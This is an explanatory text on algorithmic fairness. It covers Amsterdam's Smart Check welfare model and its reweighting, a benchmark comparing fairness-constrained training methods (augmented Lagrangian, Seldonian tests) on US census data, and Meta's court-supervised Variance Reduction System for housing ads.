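A trade-off is much more likely when developers move flags from one group to another without improving the predictions. Non-Dutch applicants had a higher false positive rate but a lower false discovery rate than Dutch applicants. If a model flags fewer non-Dutch applicants and drops the most doubtful cases first, the gap in false positive rates narrows. But the remaining flags for that group are correct more often, so the gap in false discovery rates widens. That gap did grow substantially when Amsterdam corrected its model.

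### Reweighting the training data

The Smart Check team expected the city to cancel the project if they could not remove the bias. They used reweighting, which makes some training examples count for more than others. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez et al., 2026) gives Kamiran and Calders's standard formula. An example's weight is how often its combination of group and label would occur if the two were unrelated, divided by how often that combination actually occurs.

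For example, if 47 of 100 applicants with a Western nationality and 60 of 100 with a non-Western nationality are worth investigating, the total is 107 of 200. If nationality and label were unrelated, each group would have 53.5 applicants worth investigating.

| Nationality and label | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 47 | 53.5 | 1.14 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 53 | 46.5 | 0.88 |
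| Non-Western, worth investigating | 60 | 53.5 | 0.89 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 40 | 46.5 | 1.16 |

During training, the program multiplies the loss on each application by its weight. Wrongly flagging a non-Western applicant now adds more to the loss, and failing to flag one who should be flagged adds less. Both groups have the same base rate in the weighted data, so using inputs associated with nationality reduces the loss by less than before. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions as this table. The developers needed people's nationality to set the weights, but the finished model did not use it.

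Unlike a fairness constraint, reweighting sets no limit on the gap, so developers have to retrain the model and measure the result. Ionescu and colleagues point out that it implicitly pushes a model towards flagging each group equally often, which need not equalise wrongful flags, the city's slightly different target.

They tested the method on 3,000 simulated datasets in which between 7% and 14% of people had the condition being predicted. Reweighting made the groups' rates of missed cases more similar, but partly by making the model miss more cases in the group with the higher base rate. When that group was a minority, its rate of missed cases rose by 6 percentage points, which accounted for about three quarters of the apparent improvement in fairness. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a team tracking only accuracy would not have noticed the increase.

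A missed case in medicine can leave a patient untreated, whereas a missed welfare applicant escapes an investigation but may also run up a debt that an early check would have prevented. The simulations also used accurate labels. If Amsterdam's caseworkers had labelled too many non-Western applicants as suspicious, reweighting might have partly corrected their mistake. The city could not tell from the labels alone how much of the difference between the groups was real.

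The correction worked on the city's chosen measure, giving Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. The city did not try to correct other differences. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants grew. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at choosing applications for scrutiny. Before the pilot, the city stated in the Algorithm Register that Smart Check treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

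### Who reviewed the model

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved. The Participation Council, an advisory committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, did not approve.

City staff presented Smart Check to the council in late 2021 and met its members twice more. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It thought that using year of birth to predict fraud was discriminatory and that the city was developing such systems without enough transparency or democratic control. It also thought that processing everyone's personal data was disproportionate, because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

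The developers responded by removing age and some other variables and taking more care over personal data, then continued the project. On Openresearch.amsterdam, the city says citizen participation played a crucial role. That is fair as far as the inputs are concerned, but officials went against the council's advice on whether to build the model at all.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city on its AI systems, objected to the correction itself. Equalising errors by migration background would not protect people who belonged to several groups at once, such as migrant women. His point is easy to show with 200 applicants, split equally by both nationality and gender:

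| Wrongly flagged, out of 50 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 10 | 5 |
| Non-Dutch | 5 | 10 |

The model wrongly flags 15 Dutch and 15 non-Dutch applicants, and 15 men and 15 women, so it passes both tests. Yet non-Dutch women are twice as likely as non-Dutch men to be wrongly flagged. The city could also test all four combinations of these groups, but each further characteristic divides the applicants into smaller groups, with less evidence about each.

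De Zwart reviewed the design much like a peer reviewer, but the city did not have to follow his advice. Elected politicians also had little influence at this stage. The city council first heard of Smart Check in March 2023, after years of work. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking for its approval.

In January 2024 the city council abolished the Participation Council. The official decision, Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), cites as its reason an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check. The city promised to consult organisations representing benefit recipients while it prepared a replacement.

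### The live pilot

According to Lighthouse Reports, the live pilot ran from June to August 2023, though the city says it began in April. The corrected model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and a wrongful flag could now lead to a real investigation.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Investigations mostly increased, although reducing them was a main purpose of the project. Applications flagged by the model were about as likely to deserve investigation as those flagged by caseworkers.

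According to the city's more favourable account on Openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The disagreement about performance may partly come from the choice of baseline. Smart Check replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no caseworker decisions from those months for comparison. Lighthouse Reports' account is better documented because it is based on error counts broken down by group.

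The accounts of bias differ less than they seem to, since a difference can appear in the data without being large enough to rule out chance. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. Better statistics might not have settled that question. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) notes that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far statistical measures overlap with the legal test for discrimination.

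De Koning and others wanted about a year of further testing. In early November 2023 de Zwart recommended that the city stop, and at the end of the month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot. The city council agreed to his decision the following April.

### Why the corrected model failed

Investigations probably rose because the threshold was too low. Developers had trained the model on data in which more than half of the applications were worth investigating. Suppose the first model's rates for Dutch applicants, a true positive rate of 44.4% and a false positive rate of 25.86%, had carried over to a population where 7% of applications were worth investigating. The model would have flagged 27% of applicants, and 89% of those flags would have been wrong. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags. It might also have widened or narrowed the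 gap between groups, depending on how each group's scores were distributed.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Reweighting compensates for the relationship between nationality and labels in the training data. If that relationship was weaker among 2023 applicants, the same weights would have overcorrected and the model would have flagged too many Dutch applicants, which fits the direction of the change. But the city had already tested the model on fairly recent applications, so a difference between old investigations and new applicants can't be the whole explanation. Something must also have changed between the test and the pilot, and no published analysis identifies what.

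Subjective labels could have produced such a change even if the applicants had stayed the same, because whether a flag counted as wrong depended on the official who examined it. The experts in the consequence-free test knew that nothing would happen to the applicant, while staff in the pilot were handling live cases. If the two groups had different standards, the measured bias would have changed even if the model had behaved identically.

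Chance is another possible explanation. If half of 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women (a relative difference of 22%), that would be 80 men and about 98 women. A gap at least this large would appear about one time in six even if the model were unbiased. With twice as many wrongful flags in each group, it would appear about one time in thirty. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on how many people the model wrongly flagged. The comparison of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants would be weaker still if one group was much smaller.

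The team kept the reweighted model because it closed the gap on the data they had, but some of that improvement may also have been luck that did not last. A longer pilot, with caseworkers screening a random half of the applications, would have helped to separate these explanations, but it would have exposed more people to a model that might have been discriminating against them.

### Whether to build such a model at all

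Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls on states to ban risk profiling in social security, policing and migration, which would rule out a model like Amsterdam's however thoroughly it was tested. It argues that these systems pick people out because they resemble past offenders, without concrete evidence about what they have done, and that data about people always reflect existing inequalities, which technical corrections can't remove. It also notes that governments have published very little evidence that profiling works.

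The lack of evidence of a benefit is a strong argument against Smart Check in particular. To justify scoring every applicant, the city had to show that the model found more problematic cases or spared more innocent applicants from investigation. Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot did neither. Amnesty International also claims that discrimination is built into all such profiling, which is harder to establish from one model whose bias changed direction. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent studies of how public-sector systems behave in use are still scarce.

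Supporters of the project compare it with human caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that cancelling it meant returning to caseworkers whom the city's analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold an algorithm to a higher standard than officials whose bias nobody has tried to correct systematically. A model's errors are also easier to study than a caseworker's, because developers can rerun the model on the same applications with different inputs or weights.

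This is a good argument for measuring both, but it doesn't show that the model was the better choice. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, had always considered the existing process discriminatory and still opposed Smart Check. The council's objection about proportionality would also apply to a model with identical error rates in every group. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews such systems for government ministries, would allow profiling of welfare recipients, but only under strict conditions and without protected characteristics such as gender.

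The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker heard a colleague suggest that the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person. De Zwart would have preferred an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. A mistake by such a system might result in an unnecessary letter, which is far less harmful than a wrongful investigation.

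Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who advises the city on welfare policy, said in 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. Caseworkers went back to screening the applications. The city had promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several times by the time Bodaar spoke.

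## Training classifiers under fairness constraints on census data

With a fairness constraint, developers state the largest gap between groups they will accept, and the training program works towards that limit while the model learns. Amsterdam's developers instead reweighted their training data and then checked whether the gap had closed. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2026) compared several methods for training with such constraints, using American census data. They know of no earlier benchmark of these methods on real fairness problems. No employer or government used the resulting models.

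### The census tasks

The data come from the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million households a year. The model has to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000.

The first task covers 17,917 people in Oklahoma. The researchers merged nine racial categories into two, white and non-white, and removed race from the model's inputs. In the data, 30.8% of white people and 20.7% of non-white people earned more than $50,000. The researchers used 80% of the records for training, 10% for validation (choosing settings), and 10% for testing. They used a laptop to train a small neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of simple calculations.

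The loss for each person is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer. A model that gave the right answer 80% has a loss of 0.22, and one that gave it 50% has a loss of 0.69. If θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓ for the average loss over everyone, and ℓ_W and ℓ_N for the average losses of white and non-white people, the problem is:

minimise ℓ(θ) subject to |ℓ_W(θ) − ℓ_N(θ)| ≤ 0.005

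The other task uses data from Virginia and divides people into five groups by marital status. Each group's average loss must stay within 0.05 of the mean of the five groups' losses.

The benchmark's accompanying software can define up to 5.7 billion subgroups by combining characteristics. That is many times the population of the United States, so most must be empty and have no measurable gap.

### Gradient descent-ascent

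The usual way to train under such a limit is to adjust a Lagrange multiplier after each step, as in the effort example. Researchers call this gradient descent-ascent, because the parameters move downhill on the training objective while the multiplier moves uphill. A limit on an absolute gap is really two limits, one in each direction, and each has its own multiplier. For the limit ℓ_A − ℓ_B ≤ δ, the training objective is:

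ℓ + λ(ℓ_A − ℓ_B − δ)

Training then repeats four steps:

1. Update the model's parameters to lower this objective a little.
2. Measure the violation, ℓ_A − ℓ_B − δ.
3. Add the violation, multiplied by a step size, to λ, without letting λ fall below zero.
4. Start again with the new λ.

Suppose a constraint limits the gap in average loss between groups A and B to 0.005, and its multiplier λ is 0.20. If the model's average loss is 0.48 for group A and 0.44 for group B, the gap is 0.04, which exceeds the limit by 0.035. With a step size of 1, λ rises to 0.235.

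The average loss is 0.3ℓ_A + 0.7ℓ_B, so collecting the terms for each group gives an objective of (0.3 + λ)ℓ_A + (0.7 − λ)ℓ_B, minus a constant. At λ = 0.235, group A has a weight of 0.535 and group B has a weight of 0.465. Gradient descent-ascent therefore reweights the groups, as Amsterdam did, but it keeps changing the weights in response to the measured gap.

In the same formula, if λ rose above 0.7, the weight on group B would become negative, and training could lower the objective by making predictions about group B worse. A model can satisfy a limit on the gap between groups without improving anyone's predictions, simply by making worse predictions about the better-served group.

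### Why flagging rates need smooth substitutes

Most fairness measures people care about are rates, such as the share of each group that a model flags. Like the error rate, they provide no useful gradient for training. Suppose a model flags anyone with a score of at least 0.5, and the four people in a group have scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.46 and 0.7. The model flags one of them, or 25%. If a training step raises the 0.46 to 0.47, the rate stays at 25%. It jumps to 50% only when that score reaches 0.5. The rate's gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

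The average score is one possible smooth substitute. In this example, it increases from 0.415 to 0.4175 when the third score rises by 0.01, which gives gradient descent a direction. But equal average scores do not guarantee equal flagging rates. Four people with scores of 0.4 have the same average as two people at 0.8 and two at 0, yet the model flags nobody in the first group and half of the second.

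The census benchmark uses the loss as a substitute for the actual rate. For example, developers can approximate a limit on the gap in false negative rates by limiting the gap in average loss among people who actually earn more than $50,000. In 2019, Andrew Cotter and colleagues proposed a compromise that uses a smooth substitute to update the model and the actual rate to determine whether the multiplier rises or falls.

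### What the augmented Lagrangian adds

Gradient descent-ascent can swing back and forth without settling. The augmented Lagrangian method reduces this problem by adding the square of the violation to the objective. If c is the violation and ρ is a positive number that the developers choose, the objective becomes:

ℓ + λc + (ρ/2)c²

When the constraint sets an upper limit on the gap, a slack variable absorbs the difference between the gap and the limit, so the squared term does not penalize a model whose gap is below the limit.

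In the cosine problem of Ramirez and colleagues, the goal is to minimize cos(x) while keeping sin(x) at or below 0.5. The solution is x = π/6, with a multiplier of 0.577. With that multiplier, the ordinary Lagrangian has a second derivative of −1.155 at π/6, so the solution is a local maximum and gradient descent moves away from it. The squared term adds 0.75ρ to the second derivative, which makes the solution a local minimum for any ρ above about 1.54. In the effort example, the same term would stop the split from jumping between its extremes, because a small change in the multiplier would then move the best split only slightly.

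Kliachkin and colleagues tested a plain augmented Lagrangian method and a smoothed version, which also discourages the parameters from moving far from a running average of their earlier values. Both methods penalize the square of the constraint violation, which they estimate from small random samples of the data called mini-batches. Squaring a noisy estimate can make a satisfied constraint appear violated. If the true violation is zero but the estimates are equally likely to be 0.02 and −0.02, their squares average 0.0004. The methods avoid this by using two independent samples, one to estimate the size of the violation and one to estimate its gradient.

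Two of the methods tested do not use multipliers. The switching subgradient method estimates the constraint violation at every step. If the estimate is below a small tolerance, the step reduces the loss, and otherwise it reduces the violation. Stochastic Ghost solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find a direction that lowers the loss while keeping an approximation of the constraint within a relaxed limit.

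### Results in Oklahoma

The researchers compared these four methods with ordinary training and with a fixed penalty on differences in accuracy. They ran each method ten times, and the table gives the average results on the test set. Each gap is the average distance of the two groups' rates from their mean, so a gap of zero means the two rates are equal.

| Training method | Gap in high-income predictions | Gap in true and false positive rates | Gap in reliability of predictions | Error rate |
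|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 0.098 | 0.155 | 0.061 | 20.9% |
| Fixed penalty | 0.091 | 0.141 | 0.056 | 21.1% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.058 | 0.114 | 0.221 | 24.4% |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 0.083 | 0.108 | 0.046 | 22.3% |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.086 | 0.123 | 0.057 | 23.9% |
| Switching subgradient | 0.103 | 0.168 | 0.066 | 21.2% |

"Reliability" here means how often people who receive a given prediction earn more than $50,000. Like the false discovery rate, it is calculated among people with the same prediction, whereas the previous column covers error rates among people with the same true outcome.

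The smoothed augmented Lagrangian performed best overall. Compared with ordinary training, it reduced the gap in true and false positive rates by 30% and also narrowed the other two gaps. Its error rate was 1.4 percentage points higher, which is less than the variation between runs of ordinary training. These error rates are less impressive than they look, because a model predicting a low income for everybody would be wrong about only 30.8% of white people and 20.7% of non-white people.

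The plain augmented Lagrangian had the smallest gap in high-income predictions but by far the largest gap in reliability. On the training data its reliability gap was only 0.057, slightly smaller than that of ordinary training, so a team could not have detected the problem from the training results alone.

The switching method satisfied the limit on the loss gap better than any other method, yet all three of its fairness gaps on the test set were larger than those of ordinary training. This is probably because of how it satisfied the limit. Its average loss on the validation set was 0.567, compared with 0.406 for ordinary training and about 0.7 before any training, and its predicted probabilities clustered in the middle of the scale.

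A model can shrink the loss gap by assigning probabilities close to 50% for everyone. Suppose it always gives 51% to the answer it predicts. Its loss is 0.673 when it is right and 0.713 when it is wrong, a difference of 0.04. If its error rate is ten percentage points higher for one group than for the other, the loss gap is a tenth of that difference, or 0.004, which satisfies the limit of 0.005. A confident model that predicted the same answers would make the same mistakes but have a much larger loss gap.

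Equal loss is also a doubtful definition of fairness when base rates differ. A model that assigned everyone their group's base rate as their probability of a high income would have an average loss of 0.62 for white people and 0.51 for non-white people. High incomes are rarer among non-white people in these data, so their outcomes are easier to predict. A constraint on the loss gap would therefore direct training towards improving this model's predictions for white people. The loss gap is a proxy for fairness, and optimising against it can go wrong as it can with any other proxy.

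### No guarantee for the full problem

A convergence guarantee is a proof that a training method will approach a solution if certain conditions hold. Ordinary, unconstrained training of networks like this one has such a guarantee. Kliachkin and colleagues reviewed the constrained methods published before their paper and found none with a guarantee for the full fairness problem.

A combination of features makes the problem difficult. The program can only estimate the loss and the gap from samples. The constraint is an upper limit, whereas many existing proofs cover only equality constraints. A neural network's loss is also not convex and has kinks, where the gradient changes abruptly.

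Of the methods reviewed, only the three chosen for the tests allow both a sampled constraint and an upper limit, and each method's proof makes an assumption that the census task doesn't satisfy. The proof for the smoothed augmented Lagrangian covers only linear constraints. Stochastic Ghost's proof requires functions without kinks. The switching method's proof allows kinks but requires the functions to become convex when a large enough quadratic term is added, which isn't guaranteed for a neural network.

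Without a proof, a developer who sets a limit of 0.005 for training has no assurance that the finished model will stay within it, even on the training data. A method without a proof can still work well, as ordinary deep learning did for years. On the Oklahoma validation set, none of the 12 settings the researchers tried for the augmented Lagrangian methods brought the average violation below 0.007.

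### Constraints or fixed penalties

Ramirez and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty is the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements, even if constrained training comes without guarantees. They object that in some cases no fixed weight gives the right answer, that a team can easily lower a weight quietly, and that finding a suitable weight takes too much effort.

The effect of a penalty weight depends on the units and sizes of the loss and the penalised quantity, so a weight that suits one dataset may be useless on another, and a team with several requirements has to tune all the weights together. Updating a multiplier also requires a step size, but a bad step size only leads to a poor solution of the intended problem, whereas a bad penalty weight changes the problem being solved.

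Ramirez and colleagues trained a network with at least half of its connections switched off. They needed seven complete training runs to find a penalty weight that left between 49% and 51% of the connections active, whereas a constrained method can reach such a target in one run. Adjusting a multiplier made each run only about 2% slower in this experiment and about 5% slower in their classification experiment.

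The example is weaker than it first appears because one of the first two runs in the search had already met the requirement to keep at most half of the connections. That run kept 25%, and its network classified 99.97% of the training examples correctly, compared with 99.99% for the network at the end of the search. The researchers needed the other five runs only because they wanted to get close to the limit. Overshooting lowered accuracy by ten percentage points in their classification experiment, but it made almost no difference here.

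The Virginia task provides a fairer comparison, because it applies both approaches to the same fairness problem. Kliachkin and colleagues report these averages on the validation set:

| Training method | Average loss | Violation of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.432 | 0.075 |
| Penalty weight 0.3 | 0.475 | 0.030 |
| Penalty weight 0.4 | 0.512 | 0.001 |
| Penalty weight 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.000 |
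| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian, four settings | 0.530 to 0.542 | 0.000 |

A penalty weight of 0.4 almost met the limit and gave a lower loss than the constrained method did at any setting. This is the best reply to Ramirez and colleagues because it shows a well-chosen penalty doing at least as well as a constraint on a real fairness problem with a non-convex model, and each run took only a minute.

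The table also supports part of the case for constraints. Reducing the penalty weight from 0.4 to 0.3 raised the violation from 0.001 to 0.030, while the constrained method met the limit at all four settings. If a regulator tightened the limit from 0.05 to 0.03, a team using the constrained method would change one number and retrain, but a team using a penalty would have to search for a new weight. This difference matters much more when a model takes weeks to train rather than a minute.

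Constrained methods can need a lot of tuning too. On the Oklahoma data, the researchers tried 19 settings for Stochastic Ghost and 12 for the switching method, but only seven for the fixed penalty. None of the 12 let the switching method both stay within the limit and reduce the loss as far as the other methods did. Ramirez and colleagues concede that multipliers can oscillate and that the usual remedies add settings of their own. They reply that a penalty just moves the difficulty into the choice of weight.

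### Limits that no model can meet

A model can always satisfy a limit on a single gap between groups, but it may be useless. For example, a model that gives everybody a 50% chance of a high income has the same loss for every group. Several requirements together may be impossible to satisfy. In Amsterdam, every error measure could not be equalised at once because base rates differed between groups. A fairness limit may also be incompatible with a minimum accuracy.

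If developers impose requirements that the model cannot satisfy, the violation never disappears and the multiplier keeps growing. The constraint then dominates the objective, and the model gets steadily worse at its task. A fixed penalty does less damage because its weight stays the same, so training ends in some compromise.

Ramirez and colleagues consider the growing multiplier useful because it signals that the constraint may be impossible to satisfy. In the census benchmark, the augmented Lagrangian program resets the multiplier to zero if it reaches 10. This keeps training stable, but a developer who checks only the final value could miss the signal. A fixed penalty gives no comparable signal, because the objective never includes the required level.

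### Why a limit met in training can fail on new data

The gap between groups measured on the training set is partly due to chance. Because training adjusts the model until the measured gap is small, the model can fit accidents in the data as well as real patterns. For instance, it might fit a few unusual members of the smaller group whose cases account for most of the gap. It would then satisfy the limit on the training set but exceed it on new people.

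In Virginia, the model trained with a penalty met all five limits on the training data but eventually exceeded the limit for divorced people on the test data. Models trained with constraints can also meet their limits on training data and exceed them on test data.

The problem is worst for small groups, because a few people can change their averages. Checking a separate test set helps, but a test set is also a sample, so a model with an unacceptable gap can pass by luck. Developers need to know how large the true gap could plausibly be, given the gap they measured.

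### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published in the journal *Science* in 2019, build this question into the training algorithm. They call their algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels who makes predictions about society using probability. The user chooses a measure of undesirable behaviour, g, which is above zero when a model is unacceptable, and a tolerated probability of failure, δ. (This δ is a probability, unlike the limit on the gap above.) If D is the training data and a(D) is the model that the algorithm returns, the algorithm must satisfy:

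Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability refers to the random choice of data. If many teams each collected their own data and ran the algorithm with δ set to 5%, at most about one in twenty would get an unacceptable model. A particular model is either acceptable or not, and the formula does not give the probability that it is acceptable.

The algorithm splits the data in two. It uses one part to choose a candidate, the model with the best predicted performance among those likely to pass a test on the other part. The test calculates an upper bound on the candidate's undesirable behaviour. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The choice of candidate must not depend on the test data, or the test would be biased in the candidate's favour.

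The convergence guarantee that Kliachkin and colleagues found missing would mean that training finds a good model that respects the limit. The Seldonian guarantee covers only the risk of returning a bad model, so an algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would satisfy it. A developer could combine the two approaches by training a candidate with an augmented Lagrangian and then applying the safety test.

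### A worked example with Hoeffding's inequality

The strictest version of the test uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to be from its true value. It assumes only that the observations are independent and lie within a known range. For a rate measured on n people, the true value exceeds the measured value by more than the following margin with probability at most α:

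√(ln(1/α) / (2n))

Suppose a model may flag group A at a rate at most 0.10 higher than group B's, and the measured gap on held-out data is 0.03. For 95% confidence, the developers can allow a 2.5% chance of error for each group (α = 0.025). They add the resulting margin of error to group A's rate and subtract it from group B's to get the largest plausible gap.

| People per group | Margin for each group | Upper bound on the gap | Result |
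|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.03 + 0.086 = 0.116 | No Solution Found |
| 4,000 | 0.021 | 0.03 + 0.043 = 0.073 | Model returned |

The measured gap is the same in both rows and far below the limit. With this method, the developers can rule out a true gap above 0.10 with 4,000 people per group but not with 1,000. The test would first pass at about 1,510 people per group. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size, so halving it takes four times as many people.

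A failed test is therefore not evidence that the model is unfair. The model may fail even when there are enough data, because the bound on each group's rate is cautious. Applying Hoeffding's inequality once, to the difference between the two rates, gives an upper bound of 0.085 with 1,000 people per group, and the same model passes. Developers must choose the form of the test in advance, because trying several and keeping the most favourable result would defeat its purpose.

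Another option is an approximate test, such as Student's t-test, which assumes that averages roughly follow a bell curve. If the model flagged 20% of group A and 17% of group B, with 1,000 people in each group, such a test would put the upper bound on the gap at about 0.059. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations quasi-Seldonian. In a test on artificial data, their strict algorithm needed about 300,000 records to return a model more than half the time, compared with about 10,000 for the approximate version.

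A stricter limit also requires more data. If Oklahoma's limit of 0.005 applied to a gap in flagging rates, the separate Hoeffding bounds would require about 295,000 people per group even if the measured gap were zero. The Oklahoma dataset has fewer than 18,000 people in total, and this test cannot confirm that a model satisfies such a strict limit with so little data.

### How Seldonian algorithms performed

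Thomas and colleagues tested the approximate version of their Seldonian method on records from 43,303 Brazilian university students. The models predicted each student's grade average over the first three semesters from nine entrance exam scores. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, and the average errors for the two groups differed by 0.27 or 0.28 points on a four-point scale. The researchers set a limit of 0.05 on this difference, at roughly 95% confidence. The Seldonian models had differences of 0.03 or less but were slightly less accurate overall.

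When a fixed penalty was used on the same data, the difference was still 0.26 with a weight of 0.1 and 0.04 with a weight of 1. The weight of 1 met the limit on average, but the researchers could not be confident that it would do so reliably.

They then changed the task to a yes-or-no prediction of whether a student's average would reach 3.0, and tested five definitions of fairness with datasets of different sizes. The Seldonian algorithms stayed below the 5% failure rate throughout. Two established fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each returned unfair models under at least one definition. Neither was designed for all five definitions, which made part of the comparison unfair, but they also failed on the definitions they were designed for when data were scarce. The Seldonian algorithms' greater reliability came with lower accuracy in some cases, and they often returned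 no model when datasets were small.

The same approach works for problems other than fairness. In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, an algorithm adjusted the rule that sets a patient's insulin dose before a meal. A standard algorithm often proposed rules that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the starting rule with one to five months of data. The standard algorithm also lacked a safety test, so the experiment is better evidence for testing candidate rules than for preferring constraints to penalties.

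"No Solution Found" is most useful when there is an acceptable fallback, such as the patient's existing treatment. In Amsterdam the fallback would have been the caseworkers, whose own decisions the city had found to be biased. After this result, a developer under pressure to deliver may also train another model and test it on the same held-out data, which weakens the guarantee. If each of twenty unacceptable models had an independent 5% chance of passing, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed.

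The guarantee also applies only to people like those in the data. If the applicants change, or officials judge cases by a different standard, a model that passed the test can exceed its limit. A Seldonian test on Amsterdam's old investigations would not have covered the pilot if the applicants or the standard had changed in the meantime.

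## Meta's advertising system under a court-supervised fairness target

Developers can also keep measuring the gap between groups while a system is in use and correct it whenever it grows too large. Meta began doing this for US housing ads in 2023, after the Justice Department accused it of discriminating in who saw them.

### How an ad auction skews delivery

Whenever a user of Facebook or Instagram reaches a space for an ad, Meta's software runs an auction between the ads aimed at that user. The ad with the highest total value wins:

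total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that Meta's machine learning controls all three quantities. Advertisers generally just set a budget, and Meta bids for them.

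Suppose a landlord bids $1 per click for an ad whose quality score is worth 1 cent. If Meta predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click, the ad is worth 4 cents in an auction to reach a man and 3 cents in an auction to reach a woman. Against a rival ad worth 3.5 cents, it wins every auction for men and loses every auction for women, although the landlord aimed it at both. Real rival ads vary in value, so the result is usually less extreme, but a small difference in predictions can still produce a large difference in who sees the ad.

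Delivery can also be uneven when the predictions are equal for both groups, if other advertisers bid more to reach one of them. In 2019, Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker reported that an ad for careers in science and technology reached fewer women than men because showing ads to women cost more.

Also in 2019, Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues isolated the effect of Facebook's software by running different ads aimed at the same audience. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black. Delivery of housing ads was also skewed by race. The researchers then made some ad images almost completely transparent, so that software could still read them but people saw a blank. Delivery remained skewed, which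 is strong evidence that the software sorted the ads by content before any user had reacted to them.

### The 2022 settlement

In 2016, the investigative news organisation ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans from seeing their ads. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) later opened its own complaint, charged the company with discrimination in 2019 and referred the case to the Justice Department. The experiments took place in the same year as the charge, so they probably did more to support the case than to start it.

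The Justice Department filed its complaint on 21 June 2022, and a federal court in New York approved a settlement six days later. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, Meta agreed to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing ads. This tool found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. Meta also agreed not to offer housing advertisers any targeting options related to characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act. The civil penalty was $115,054, which was the maximum under the Act but a trivial sum for Meta.

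The settlement's more demanding term required Meta to build a new system to reduce the disparities in ad delivery, subject to the Justice Department's approval. The case was the department's first against algorithmic bias under the Act, and the settlement placed Meta's ad targeting and delivery under court supervision for the first time. In January 2023 the two sides agreed on numerical targets for the system. The department told the judge that this agreement extended the settlement to 27 June 2026.

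### Measuring the gap

Meta's engineers describe the new Variance Reduction System (VRS) in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The VRS compares the people who could have seen an ad with the people who did, counting in impressions (one impression is one showing of an ad to one user).

The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind in the past 30 days. The eligible ratio for a group is its share of all the ads that this audience saw in that time. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions of the ad in question. The gap between them, which Meta calls variance although it is not the variance of statistics, is:

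variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

The sum runs over two groups for sex and four for race.

| | Black | Hispanic | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible ratio | 15% | 20% | 55% | 10% |
| Delivery ratio | 9% | 16% | 65% | 10% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 6 | 4 | 10 | 0 |

In this invented example, the differences add up to 20 points, so the variance is 10%. Moving a tenth of the impressions from white users to Black and Hispanic users would close the gap.

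The baseline gives more weight to people who use Meta's apps heavily. Suppose an audience consists of 100 men who each saw 300 ads last month and 100 women who each saw 200. The eligible ratio is then 60% male, and an ad with 60% of its impressions going to men has no variance.

### Estimating race and protecting privacy

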